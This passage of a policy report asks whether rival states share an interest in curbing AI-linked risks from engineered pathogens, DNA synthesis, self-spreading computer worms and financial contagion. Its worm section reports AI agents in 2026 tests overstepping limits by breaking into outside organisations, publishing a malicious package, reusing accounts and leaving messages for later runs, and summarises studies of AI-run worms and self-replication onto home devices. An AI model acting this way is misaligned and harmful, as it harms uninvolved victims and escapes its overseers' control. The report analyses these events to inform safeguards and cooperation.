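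Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Nine successes are too few to detect a moderate effect in either direction, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. The pooled results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

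The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but those are now well over a year old, and newer models are much stronger. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial also struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and people get better at this with practice. The trial is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how much the best models today could help a novice if their safeguards failed.

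Testing each new generation of models in a real laboratory is slow. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead gave 57 novices written, multiple-choice and coding tasks at a computer. This approach is faster and can keep up with new models more easily, but good answers on these tasks do not always lead to completed lab work. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on biology tests and still found little difference in completion of the lab work.

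A higher chance of a release matters to both rivals. If the chance were one in 1,000 each year and AI multiplied it by 1.4, the risk would rise by the same proportion for every country the virus could reach, including those with no AI industry. But nobody knows the real starting figure, and the trial measured skill in people who had no wish to cause harm.

### Could a state control it?

A state would probably find it very difficult to confine a contagious pathogen to an enemy or to protect its own people from it. Infected travelers could carry the disease back from the enemy country. The state also could not count on a biological difference to spare its own people, because populations migrate and intermarry, and viruses change as they spread.

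A government that tried to vaccinate its own people before an attack would have to develop and test a vaccine, make hundreds of millions of doses and administer them without foreign doctors or intelligence agencies noticing. If it succeeded, its people's good health during a global catastrophe would point to it as the culprit. The virus could also mutate until the vaccine protected them poorly.

The best counter-argument is that a leader who cared mainly about relative gains might be tempted to release a pathogen, because a state does not need complete protection to suffer less than its rival. China's Covid-19 figures for 2020 and 2021 suggest that strict controls can hold deaths near zero for two years, even without warning or, at first, a vaccine. A government that knew what was coming could stock its hospitals, close its borders early and vaccinate its army and officials in secret.

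Releasing a pathogen would still be an enormous gamble for a state that had vaccinated its own people. Closing its borders before anyone else knew of the disease would give the plan away, and the controls would have to last until the virus stopped circulating abroad. The state would also lose its export markets and risk retaliation, possibly nuclear. A few rulers might misjudge these risks, so the possibility weakens the shared interest but doesn't remove it. The same problem doesn't arise with accidents or small groups, because neither a careless laboratory nor a terrorist group can vaccinate a country.

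### DNA orders

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that build it to order, and some laboratories own benchtop machines that print it. Many companies screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening in one country also protects others, since an outbreak it prevents might have spread to all of them.

Screening looks like a weakest-link problem, because a company that skips the checks can supply a buyer every other company has refused. According to Longterm Wiki, a map by IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, lists more than 700 suppliers, with data covering 81 countries. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has only about 40 members, though many are large multinationals.

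But partial screening protects people more than the pure weakest-link rule implies. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen by 2030. With 700 suppliers, that could leave almost 140 that do not. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to preserve "strategic ambiguity" about which suppliers might let an order through. Someone who cannot tell which suppliers screen has about a four in five chance of being screened, and may be reported to the police. Each additional company that screens then improves everyone's safety, as under the summed-effort rule.

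AI makes screening harder because software can design sequences that differ from those on existing lists. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs that their developers had recently updated for this problem. Two detected AI-altered sequences reliably, and the other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz still called for new approaches because the design tools are also improving.

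The American government has just tightened its rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. It first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later tied screening to research funding, but an executive order in 2025 left that requirement in doubt (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Under a new policy issued on November 5, 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, which have to screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

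The new U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover companies and laboratories that have only private money, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Two bipartisan bills before Congress could close that gap. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The new policy also applies only inside the United States, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted in a report for China Science Daily by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

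China had no law requiring gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders as of September 2025, according to Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) in *基因合成筛查的机制及应用*, who found none in any other country either. Chinese companies do screen, but their standards vary. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) reported a survey in which Chinese companies applied stricter standards to foreign orders than to domestic ones and worried about the cost of compulsory screening. China accounted for about an eighth of the world market in 2023 (0.9 billion of 7.16 billion yuan).

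China's stricter export checks protect other countries less than they seem to. They make it harder to buy dangerous DNA from China for delivery abroad, but an outbreak that began with an order inside China would still spread to other countries. The new American policy has a similar weakness, since a privately funded laboratory in California could cause an epidemic in Shanghai. Each country's safety therefore depends partly on the other's rules, which were written with domestic researchers in mind.

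Britain also issued screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026). The International Organization for Standardization has published a standard for synthetic genes. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) recommends that members of the treaty banning biological weapons recognize screening as consistent with it. None of these measures yet binds American and Chinese companies to the same rules.

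Rival states may be able to end up with similar precautions without negotiating a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies could adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. That could work for companies that export, but it gives companies that sell only at home no reason to change.

### The price of working together

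Even the market route raises suspicion in China. Wang and colleagues explain that the American guidelines tell suppliers to check foreign orders and customers against American export-control lists. A Chinese laboratory that used a screening service built on those rules would be submitting to American trade restrictions, and might be sending data about its research abroad. Wang and colleagues conclude that China urgently needs its own screening system, and that it should also help write international standards. They agree that the risk crosses borders, but describe screening as partly a contest between states.

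Sharing knowledge is a bigger problem. To compare their defenses in full, the two countries would have to tell each other which sequences worry them most, what their screening software misses and which companies are lax. That information would be as useful to a weapons program, or to a terrorist who got hold of it, as to the other side's regulators. Sentinel Bio's case for ambiguity applies to governments too, because each additional official who sees a list of lax suppliers could leak it.

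China and the United States are already restricting scientific exchange in this area. In October 2026, China published a draft policy that would ban or restrict the export of several biomedical technologies, including platforms for "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new abilities (Liu, 2026, *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*). The July American policy on high-risk biology treats international research without proper oversight as too risky to pursue, according to National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). These rules may keep dangerous techniques from spreading, but they also reduce the contact through which each side could learn how careful the other is.

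Rival states can take precautions here more easily than they can share information. Each government could require its own companies to screen every order without revealing anything about its research. Each would still want evidence that the other was doing so, and an independent body could provide it by testing suppliers in both countries and publishing only each country's overall pass rate. This would show each side how well the other's precautions work without identifying the weak suppliers.

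### Rating the harm

These ratings are for a virus that spreads easily between people, released by accident or by a small group. The last column shows how each test bears on whether rival states share an interest.

| Test | Rating | Effect on a shared interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Very high. Border closures delay arrival by days or weeks. | Strengthens it |
| Symmetry | Moderate and uncertain. Both countries are exposed, but deaths depend heavily on each government's response. | Strengthens it somewhat |
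| Control | Very low for accidents and small groups. A state might overestimate its own. | Strengthens it |
| Dependence | High. Either country's laboratories and DNA suppliers could endanger both. | Strengthens it |
| Cost of the remedy | Low for screening at home, high for exchanging details of dangerous biology. | Weakens it for information, much less for restraint |

For a poison such as ricin, reach and dependence would be lower and control higher, because an attacker could choose the victims. An AI model that helped someone make such a weapon would still be dangerous, but each government could reasonably treat it as a matter of its own security.

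## How far self-spreading cyberattacks travel

Computer worms have already caused worldwide outbreaks, which engineered pathogens, as far as anyone knows, have not. Two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread through dozens of countries in 2017 and are still the best evidence of how far a cyberattack can travel without anyone steering it. AI might help worms get into machines that older worms could not, and AI systems that developers were testing in 2026 reached other people's computers.

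### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry appeared on May 12, 2017. It locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded $300 in bitcoin to release them. Within two days Europol, the European Union's police agency, had counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. In England it disrupted 81 of the 236 trusts that run public hospitals, according to the National Audit Office, and thousands of patients had appointments cancelled.

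The worm also hit America's main rivals. Russia's interior ministry reported about 1,000 infected computers, and the Moscow security company Kaspersky detected more attacks in Russia than anywhere else. Chinese state media reported infections at nearly 30,000 institutions, many of them universities, and some PetroChina filling stations could not take electronic payments. These counts are rough, because a whole office network can look like one victim from the outside.

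The outbreak ended partly by luck, when a British security researcher registered a web address he had found in the program and only later learned that this had switched the program off.

NotPetya began in Ukraine on June 27, 2017, with a corrupted update to widely used accounting software. It looked like WannaCry, but its purpose was evidently to destroy files, since victims who paid could not get them back. It hit Ukrainian ministries, banks, airports and power companies, and one Ukrainian official estimated that it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It also spread abroad through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine.

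*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion, a figure that goes back to a White House assessment. Four of the largest victims lost about $2 billion between them: the drug company Merck, the delivery company FedEx, the French building-materials maker Saint-Gobain and the Danish shipping line Maersk. The rest of the damage is less well documented.

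NotPetya also spread to Russia, which Western governments hold responsible for the attack, reaching the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Rosneft said it kept its oil flowing by switching to backup systems, and the known damage in Russia was minor compared with Ukraine's. That damage was probably too small to make Russia's leaders regret the attack.

### What governments did about them

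Governments responded mainly by assigning blame. In December 2017 the United States accused North Korea of creating WannaCry, and Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported the accusation. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer the following September, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The United States imposed sanctions a month later, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. The European Union imposed sanctions over both attacks. Russia and North Korea denied involvement.

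Rival states cooperated very little after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. Three days after WannaCry appeared, Vladimir Putin blamed American intelligence agencies for the flaw behind it and complained that Washington had turned down a Russian offer to negotiate on cybersecurity. In June, the month of NotPetya, a United Nations group of cybersecurity experts with Russian, Chinese and American members ended its talks without agreeing on a report. In July, Donald Trump proposed a joint cybersecurity unit with Russia and dropped the idea the same day.

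An earlier version of the UN group had agreed in 2015 that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. If the Western accusations are right, Russia endorsed that principle and broke it two years later. Security companies did better at sharing information. Kaspersky and its American competitor Symantec each published evidence tying WannaCry to the same North Korean group.

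The model of two states and one precaution helps explain why governments cooperated so little. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch, or software fix, for the flaw both worms exploited had been available for months. A country that installed it protected itself against WannaCry whatever its neighbors did. Patching was worthwhile for the domestic benefit alone, so a treaty on it would have added little.

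An agreement would have been more useful for the other precaution, repairing the flaw sooner. The US National Security Agency had reportedly known about the flaw for years and kept it secret for its own operations, until hackers leaked the agency's tools in April 2017. Had the agency told Microsoft earlier, computers in Russia and China would have been safer as well. But a state that reports a flaw gives up a weapon, and each government would have to trust that its rival was doing the same, because nobody can count the flaws that a foreign intelligence agency keeps secret.

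### Worms that run an AI model

WannaCry could enter only machines with a particular flaw, so repairing that flaw stopped it. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, tested whether a worm guided by an AI model could work out a different way into each machine. Their worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics chip. It ran the model on the computers it had taken over, so its makers needed no account with an AI company.

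The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and household devices. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, by using the published warnings about them.

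On average, the worm failed to take control of almost ten of the 33 machines, and it took over nearly three more without managing to copy itself to them. The researchers had also put common weaknesses in the machines, which helped it spread. It took a week to spread to 20 machines, far slower than WannaCry, which reached 200,000 victims in about two days. The experiment is strong evidence that such a worm can work, but much weaker evidence of how far one would get on the internet, where many machines are better maintained and their owners may be watching.

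On the other hand, Guan and colleagues limited the worm in ways a criminal would not. They gave it no means of hiding and made no improvements that would mainly have helped conceal it.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, studied the cheap internet-connected devices in people's homes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded that small models may be months away from being able to spread across such devices by themselves. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI system running on eight of nine types of hardware.

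They also tested whether a bigger model could run on this kind of equipment. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that rate, writing a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes.

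Zhou and Freeman tested spreading on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When their earlier copies left notes for later ones, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

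Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They concede that the results are an upper bound because the simulated devices let anyone in without a password. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

A worm of this kind would probably spread more slowly than WannaCry, at a pace closer to that of a disease. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every 4.2 days, as COVID-19 cases did in early 2020, a worm that began on one device would reach 200,000 in about 74 days. Defenders would have weeks to respond if someone noticed the worm.

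### The test escapes of 2026

In July and August 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside computers or people during tests. All three were measuring the agents' hacking ability and had switched off safeguards that normally block such behavior.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, an American company with French founders that hosts AI models and data for users around the world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to have no internet access first got it on May 26. In July, while looking for answers to the test they were taking, they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and then into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI also found that they had used accounts on four other services.

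OpenAI staff had seen some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand what it meant. Hugging Face detected the intruders and announced an intrusion on July 16. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on July 19, and the next day the company connected its own models to the break-in, 55 days after the first unintended access to the internet.

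OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs two days later, and within a day it had found three more incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its model Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In three separate exercises, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

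In one exercise, Claude published a malicious program in a public software library. The library's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it, including one at a security company that Claude then broke into further. These were whichever systems happened to install the program, which makes this the clearest case in 2026 of AI-caused harm reaching victims nobody had chosen.

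Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed and that the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the case with the plainest connection to another country. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious one, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, an American site where programmers share their work. A volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

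AISI, a British government laboratory, was testing American models and had deliberately connected these agents to the internet, so they did not escape. Their actions reached an American platform with users all over the world, and this required no hostile intent.

| Tester | Outside systems or people affected | Delay before the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and accounts on other services | About 10 days after the first outside break-in |
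| Anthropic, first three incidents | Three organizations and 15 systems that ran the malicious program | Up to three months or more |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Outside organizations | About seven months |
| AISI | A software project and users on GitHub | Three days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not say in their public accounts which countries the victims were in. Anthropic did not identify the three organizations, as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) noted. It is therefore impossible to measure how much of the harm crossed a border, but nothing in the incidents suggests that borders hindered the agents, since they were following links and looking for weaknesses.

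OpenAI had already paused a model that left its test environment and posted on GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported two more OpenAI incidents, one of which was a break-in to a real website.

The Chinese case is less certain. In August, Frontier Security, an American firm, said that Kimi K3, the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had broken out of a test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The claim did not come from Moonshot, and the test used software from AISI, which told Wired that the firm's statements about the software were inaccurate and irresponsible. The firm did not report an attack on anyone. But if its account is broadly right, the problem is not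 confined to American laboratories. Moonshot also cannot recall Kimi K3, because it is an open-weight model.

### When a loss of control becomes a foreign problem

People often use "loss of control" for any case in which developers can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Such a system endangers other countries only to the extent that it can act over networks or copy itself. An agent that ruined its developer's research data would be a serious failure for the company, but a government on another continent could ignore it.

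In the 2026 incidents, the agents could act over networks but ran on computers that the testers owned. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible. Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself out in any of its first three incidents. Foreign victims of such a system depend on the developer to notice what is happening, because the developer is the one who can shut it down.

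A system that had copied itself to other people's machines could no longer be shut down from one place. Even a willing developer might be unable to help, and the owners of thousands of televisions in dozens of countries would have to clean up their own devices. At that stage, a company's accident would become a danger resembling an epidemic. No one has reported a system spreading this way outside a laboratory, but the Toronto worm did so inside one.

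AI agents' activity can also outlast a single run without any model being copied, and part of it is then on a foreign company's servers. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other and rebuilt their message board after the company had unknowingly wiped it. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

Delays in detection matter more when a system can copy itself. OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for ten days after their first outside break-in. At a doubling time of 4.2 days, a worm that went unnoticed for that long would reach about five devices. In three months it would reach nearly three million, if it could enter that many. Each country's safety would therefore depend on how closely the others' laboratories watch their own systems.

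### Reasons for doubt

Critics of the Anthropic study have objected that it was set up to succeed. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, pointed out on X that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "Fear isn't evidence", he wrote, as Nolan reports. The objection is fair, and Zhou and Freeman had made the point about passwords themselves. It applies less to the Toronto worm, which had to find its own way into each machine, although the researchers had made sure that the machines had weaknesses it could exploit.

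Size is another obstacle. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Watkins, a cybersecurity expert who thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present because of the resources it needs. A rough calculation supports this. Nolan reports that some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 2,500 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Few places have the equipment to run a model that large.

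By the same calculation, a model with 26 billion parameters would come to 13 gigabytes and take about 17 minutes to transfer. For now, the models that can spread easily are not the ones that could do the most damage, but smaller models have been getting more capable. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the skills needed for self-replication and found no credible threat, though the models could do many parts of the task. About a year later, Guan and colleagues built a working worm that ran on a smaller model than any of those five. The study Live Science covered found that success at self-replication had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

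It is also unclear how much the test incidents show about ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards and told the agents to hack something. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. Anthropic at first attributed its incidents more to operations than to the models, but after a longer investigation it concluded that Claude had been reckless and too ready to explain away signs that its targets were real. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but 30% is still high, and it is hard to know how well a simulation predicts behavior on the real internet.

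Live Science's experts were more worried about people using AI to attack than about AI acting on its own. That seems right for the near future, and it affects whether rival states share an interest, because many of the most capable attackers work for governments.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part in the worm study, says in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that AI could also help fix the weaknesses it helps attackers find. How much this helps depends on who installs the fixes. WannaCry did its damage two months after Microsoft had released a fix, and an off-brand television box may never receive one.

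### Aimed attacks and escapes

Most cyberattacks are not shared dangers, because the attacker chooses the target. When a state breaks into a rival's ministry to read its mail, one side gains what the other loses. An AI model that makes this easier, perhaps a stolen one, is an advantage for whoever has it.

A state can sometimes limit a worm's damage to its target even when the worm spreads widely. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges, had spread to about 100,000 computers in more than 150 countries by 2010, but it damaged machinery almost nowhere outside Iran. NotPetya's makers either did not take such care or did not want to. A state's control over a worm's damage therefore depends partly on how carefully it designs the worm.

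AI might make self-spreading attacks either easier or harder to contain. A worm that can examine each machine could, in principle, avoid harming those in its makers' country. But Guan and colleagues' worm chose its methods as it spread, so its makers could not have listed in advance what it would do to each machine. A government would find it harder to predict where such a weapon would stop spreading than where Stuxnet would.

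The table rates the two kinds of harm separately. Its right-hand column covers both worms that spread beyond their targets and AI systems that escape from a laboratory.

| Test | Aimed attack | Worm or AI system that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Low. It arrives where someone sends it. | High among connected machines with weak defenses. |
| Symmetry | Low. The attacker gains what the target loses. | Moderate. Both can lose, but a country with well-kept computers, or few of them, loses less. |
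| Control | High, though a state may overestimate it. | Low once the system has copied itself. Higher while it still runs on its developer's machines. |
| Dependence | Low. The target needs its rival's goodwill, not its carefulness. | Moderate. Defenses at home help a good deal, but a careless laboratory abroad can still do harm. |
| Cost of the remedy | Very high. The remedy is to give up a weapon. | Low for better control of tests, high for revealing secret flaws. |

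Cyberattacks that spread beyond their targets give rival states a shared interest, but a weaker one than contagious pathogens do, because a government can do more to protect itself against cyberattacks. In the extreme case, North Korea has so few computers on the open internet that a worldwide worm could hardly hurt it, and it therefore had little reason to be careful with WannaCry.

The least burdensome precautions are those the laboratories are now adopting for their own reasons, such as cutting test machines off from the internet and monitoring agents while they run. As with DNA screening, the United States and China could each require these of their own companies without giving away secrets, but it would be harder for each to check that the other was complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all turned to METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for independent reviews,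 and Anthropic is giving it wide access to records and staff. A Chinese company would be unlikely to give an American reviewer the same access, and an American company would be no more likely to give it to a Chinese reviewer.

Sharing information about worms is harder still. Guan and colleagues left important details out of their paper, briefed the Canadian government, and invited other governments to contact them. Those details could help attackers as well as defenders, so Canada would have reason to object if China accepted the invitation.

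Warnings about escapes may be the exception, because an escape and a deliberate attack look alike to the victim. Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were the cause. If those models had been in an American laboratory and the servers in a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have had good reason during those four days to suspect an American attack. A quick message through an incident channel could have corrected them, but they might not have believed it, since a state caught spying would also have good reason to call it an accident.

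## How financial shocks pass between rival economies

A financial crisis can spread across borders because countries buy each other's goods, own each other's debts and often borrow in the same currency. Economists have described several ways AI could start a crisis or speed one up, but no crisis has yet begun that way. The best evidence on how such a shock would pass between rivals comes from the 2008 crash and the 2015 Chinese sell-off, neither of which involved modern AI.

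### How AI could start or speed a crisis

The economist Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI mostly amplifies old weaknesses in the financial system. One is that many firms may come to rely on the same few models. Suppose ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling their shares on a bad day. The chance that all ten sell together is one in ten billion if they decide independently, but one in ten if they all follow one model. When they all sell, nobody remains to buy, so the price falls further than the news justifies.

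Simpler software has already contributed to sudden mass selling. Danielsson's examples are the crash of October 19, 1987, to which automatic selling programs contributed, and August 2007, when funds with the same strategies all sold at once. The danger from modern AI is still conjecture. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, calls flash crashes caused by such systems, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes, only "mechanistically plausible".

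It is also unclear whether this weakness would connect the United States and China. The leading American AI companies have generally not offered their models in mainland China, so funds in Shanghai and New York probably use different ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the funds might still react alike because, as Danielsson notes, open-weight models are trained on much the same data as the American ones.

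AI could also speed up financial crises. When a crisis starts, each bank must choose between holding its assets and selling them. Holding is safe only if most other banks hold too, and whoever sells first gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold quickly and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. Banks already use AI heavily in the departments that manage their cash. Danielsson expects it to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, which would leave governments little time to arrange a rescue. An AI system that expected no timely rescue would have more reason to sell.

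Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, using a game-theoretic model in which AI makes crises faster and more severe. Bank runs can be very fast even without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, in California, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

Banks also depend on a few technology suppliers, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has identified this dependence as a weakness, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). The FSB coordinates the work of financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States, China and Russia. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted banks and airlines in many countries. It did little damage in China, where few companies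 use CrowdStrike. Rival states are therefore less exposed to this kind of shock when they refuse to buy each other's software.

Attacks on banks can still spread harm between rival economies. In November 2023 criminals locked computers at the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, which settled trades in American government bonds for other firms. Staff reportedly sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick, and the unit temporarily owed the American bank BNY Mellon $9 billion. The market absorbed the disruption. Danielsson argues that the same attack could deepen a crisis if markets were already under stress, as they were on October 1, 2008. A bank that couldn't pay because of hackers would then look like one that had run out of money.

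A patient attacker can choose such a moment, and Danielsson thinks states are patient enough. They might also create the stress themselves, for example by spreading a fake video about a failing bank. AI makes such fakes cheaper to produce and may also make break-ins easier. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) article, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report that in over 70% of cases so far this year, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it. That is more than double the share in 2021, though the article does not establish how much of the increase is due to AI.

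| Channel | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms using the same models | Simple trading programs sold together in 1987 and 2007 | Modern AI models selling together across firms |
| Faster selling | Depositors emptied a bank within days | AI systems turning a modest shock into a run |
| Few suppliers | One faulty update disrupted banks in many countries | The failure of an AI supplier doing the same |
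| Attacks on banks | Markets absorbed costly attacks | An AI-assisted attack causing or deepening a crisis |

How soon the right-hand column could come true depends partly on how many decisions firms hand to AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes large trading firms as early users of machine learning and banks as more cautious about letting AI make core financial decisions.

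### Experiments with AI traders

In 2025, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic experiment on herding with AI models in place of people. Traders take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. Each gets a private hint about what the asset is worth and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding. The models made the rational choice 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. But models explicitly told to maximize profit could also herd when copying others was the profitable choice.

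Other experiments were less encouraging. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes a simulation called TwinMarket in which optimism spread among up to 1,000 AI investors and pushed prices up, creating bubbles. In another simulation, an AI trader that controlled posts on a social feed learned to mislead a rival that traded on public mood, which raised its own profit by about 50%.

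The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes its experiment with AI agents acting as investors in a mutual fund. Each agent decided whether to withdraw its money, knowing that a fund can fail if too many investors leave. Agents that learned by trial and error ended up withdrawing together, which left each of them worse off, even though none had told the others what it would do.

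These results conflict because they come from different kinds of agents. A language model trained on text about herding may resist it, while a program that learns only from its own gains and losses can keep repeating a bad strategy. None of the studies in the 2026 survey recorded coordination between AI systems at different firms in a live market, so nobody knows which kind of behavior would dominate in a real crisis.

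### The fall in AI shares

A drop in the value of AI companies is a separate danger because it could happen even if no bank used AI. Danielsson argues that it would threaten the whole financial system mainly through debt, especially bank-held debt that regulators don't see. If investors bought the shares with their own money, they would bear most of the losses themselves.

Eren (2026) reports in *Building AI on credit*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that long-term borrowing and complex off-balance-sheet deals are paying for a rising share of AI construction. Some of the money also moves in a circle. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that promises to buy its chips. Trouble at the AI company would then hurt both the chip maker's sales and its investment. Vamvakidis and Wu report that 14 such deals since 2023 involved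 about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

American AI shares began to fall after a record high in October 2026. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). On December 4 it was slightly lower, at 24,187, Xinhua reported.

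The effect on mainland China was smaller. The Shanghai Composite fell 1.1% the day after the Nasdaq's 5.5% fall, and International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026) credited government support with limiting the losses. The index fell 11.5%, from 3,949.91 on September 21, according to China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026), to 3,494.75 on November 25. By December 3 it had partly recovered to 3,664.02, according to RYT9's *Asia Markets* (2026).

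Chinese technology companies did much worse, but their troubles began before the American fall. Hong Kong technology shares were already dropping in June (Zhang, 2026, *Hang Seng Index heads for worst week in over a year*). Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Bubble Has Burst*, reports that three Chinese technology indexes have lost about $1.7 trillion since the end of June, and blames weak earnings and American limits on chip exports. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the decline spread from Wall Street, since some of it came from the export limits, which are a form of pressure and not contagion.

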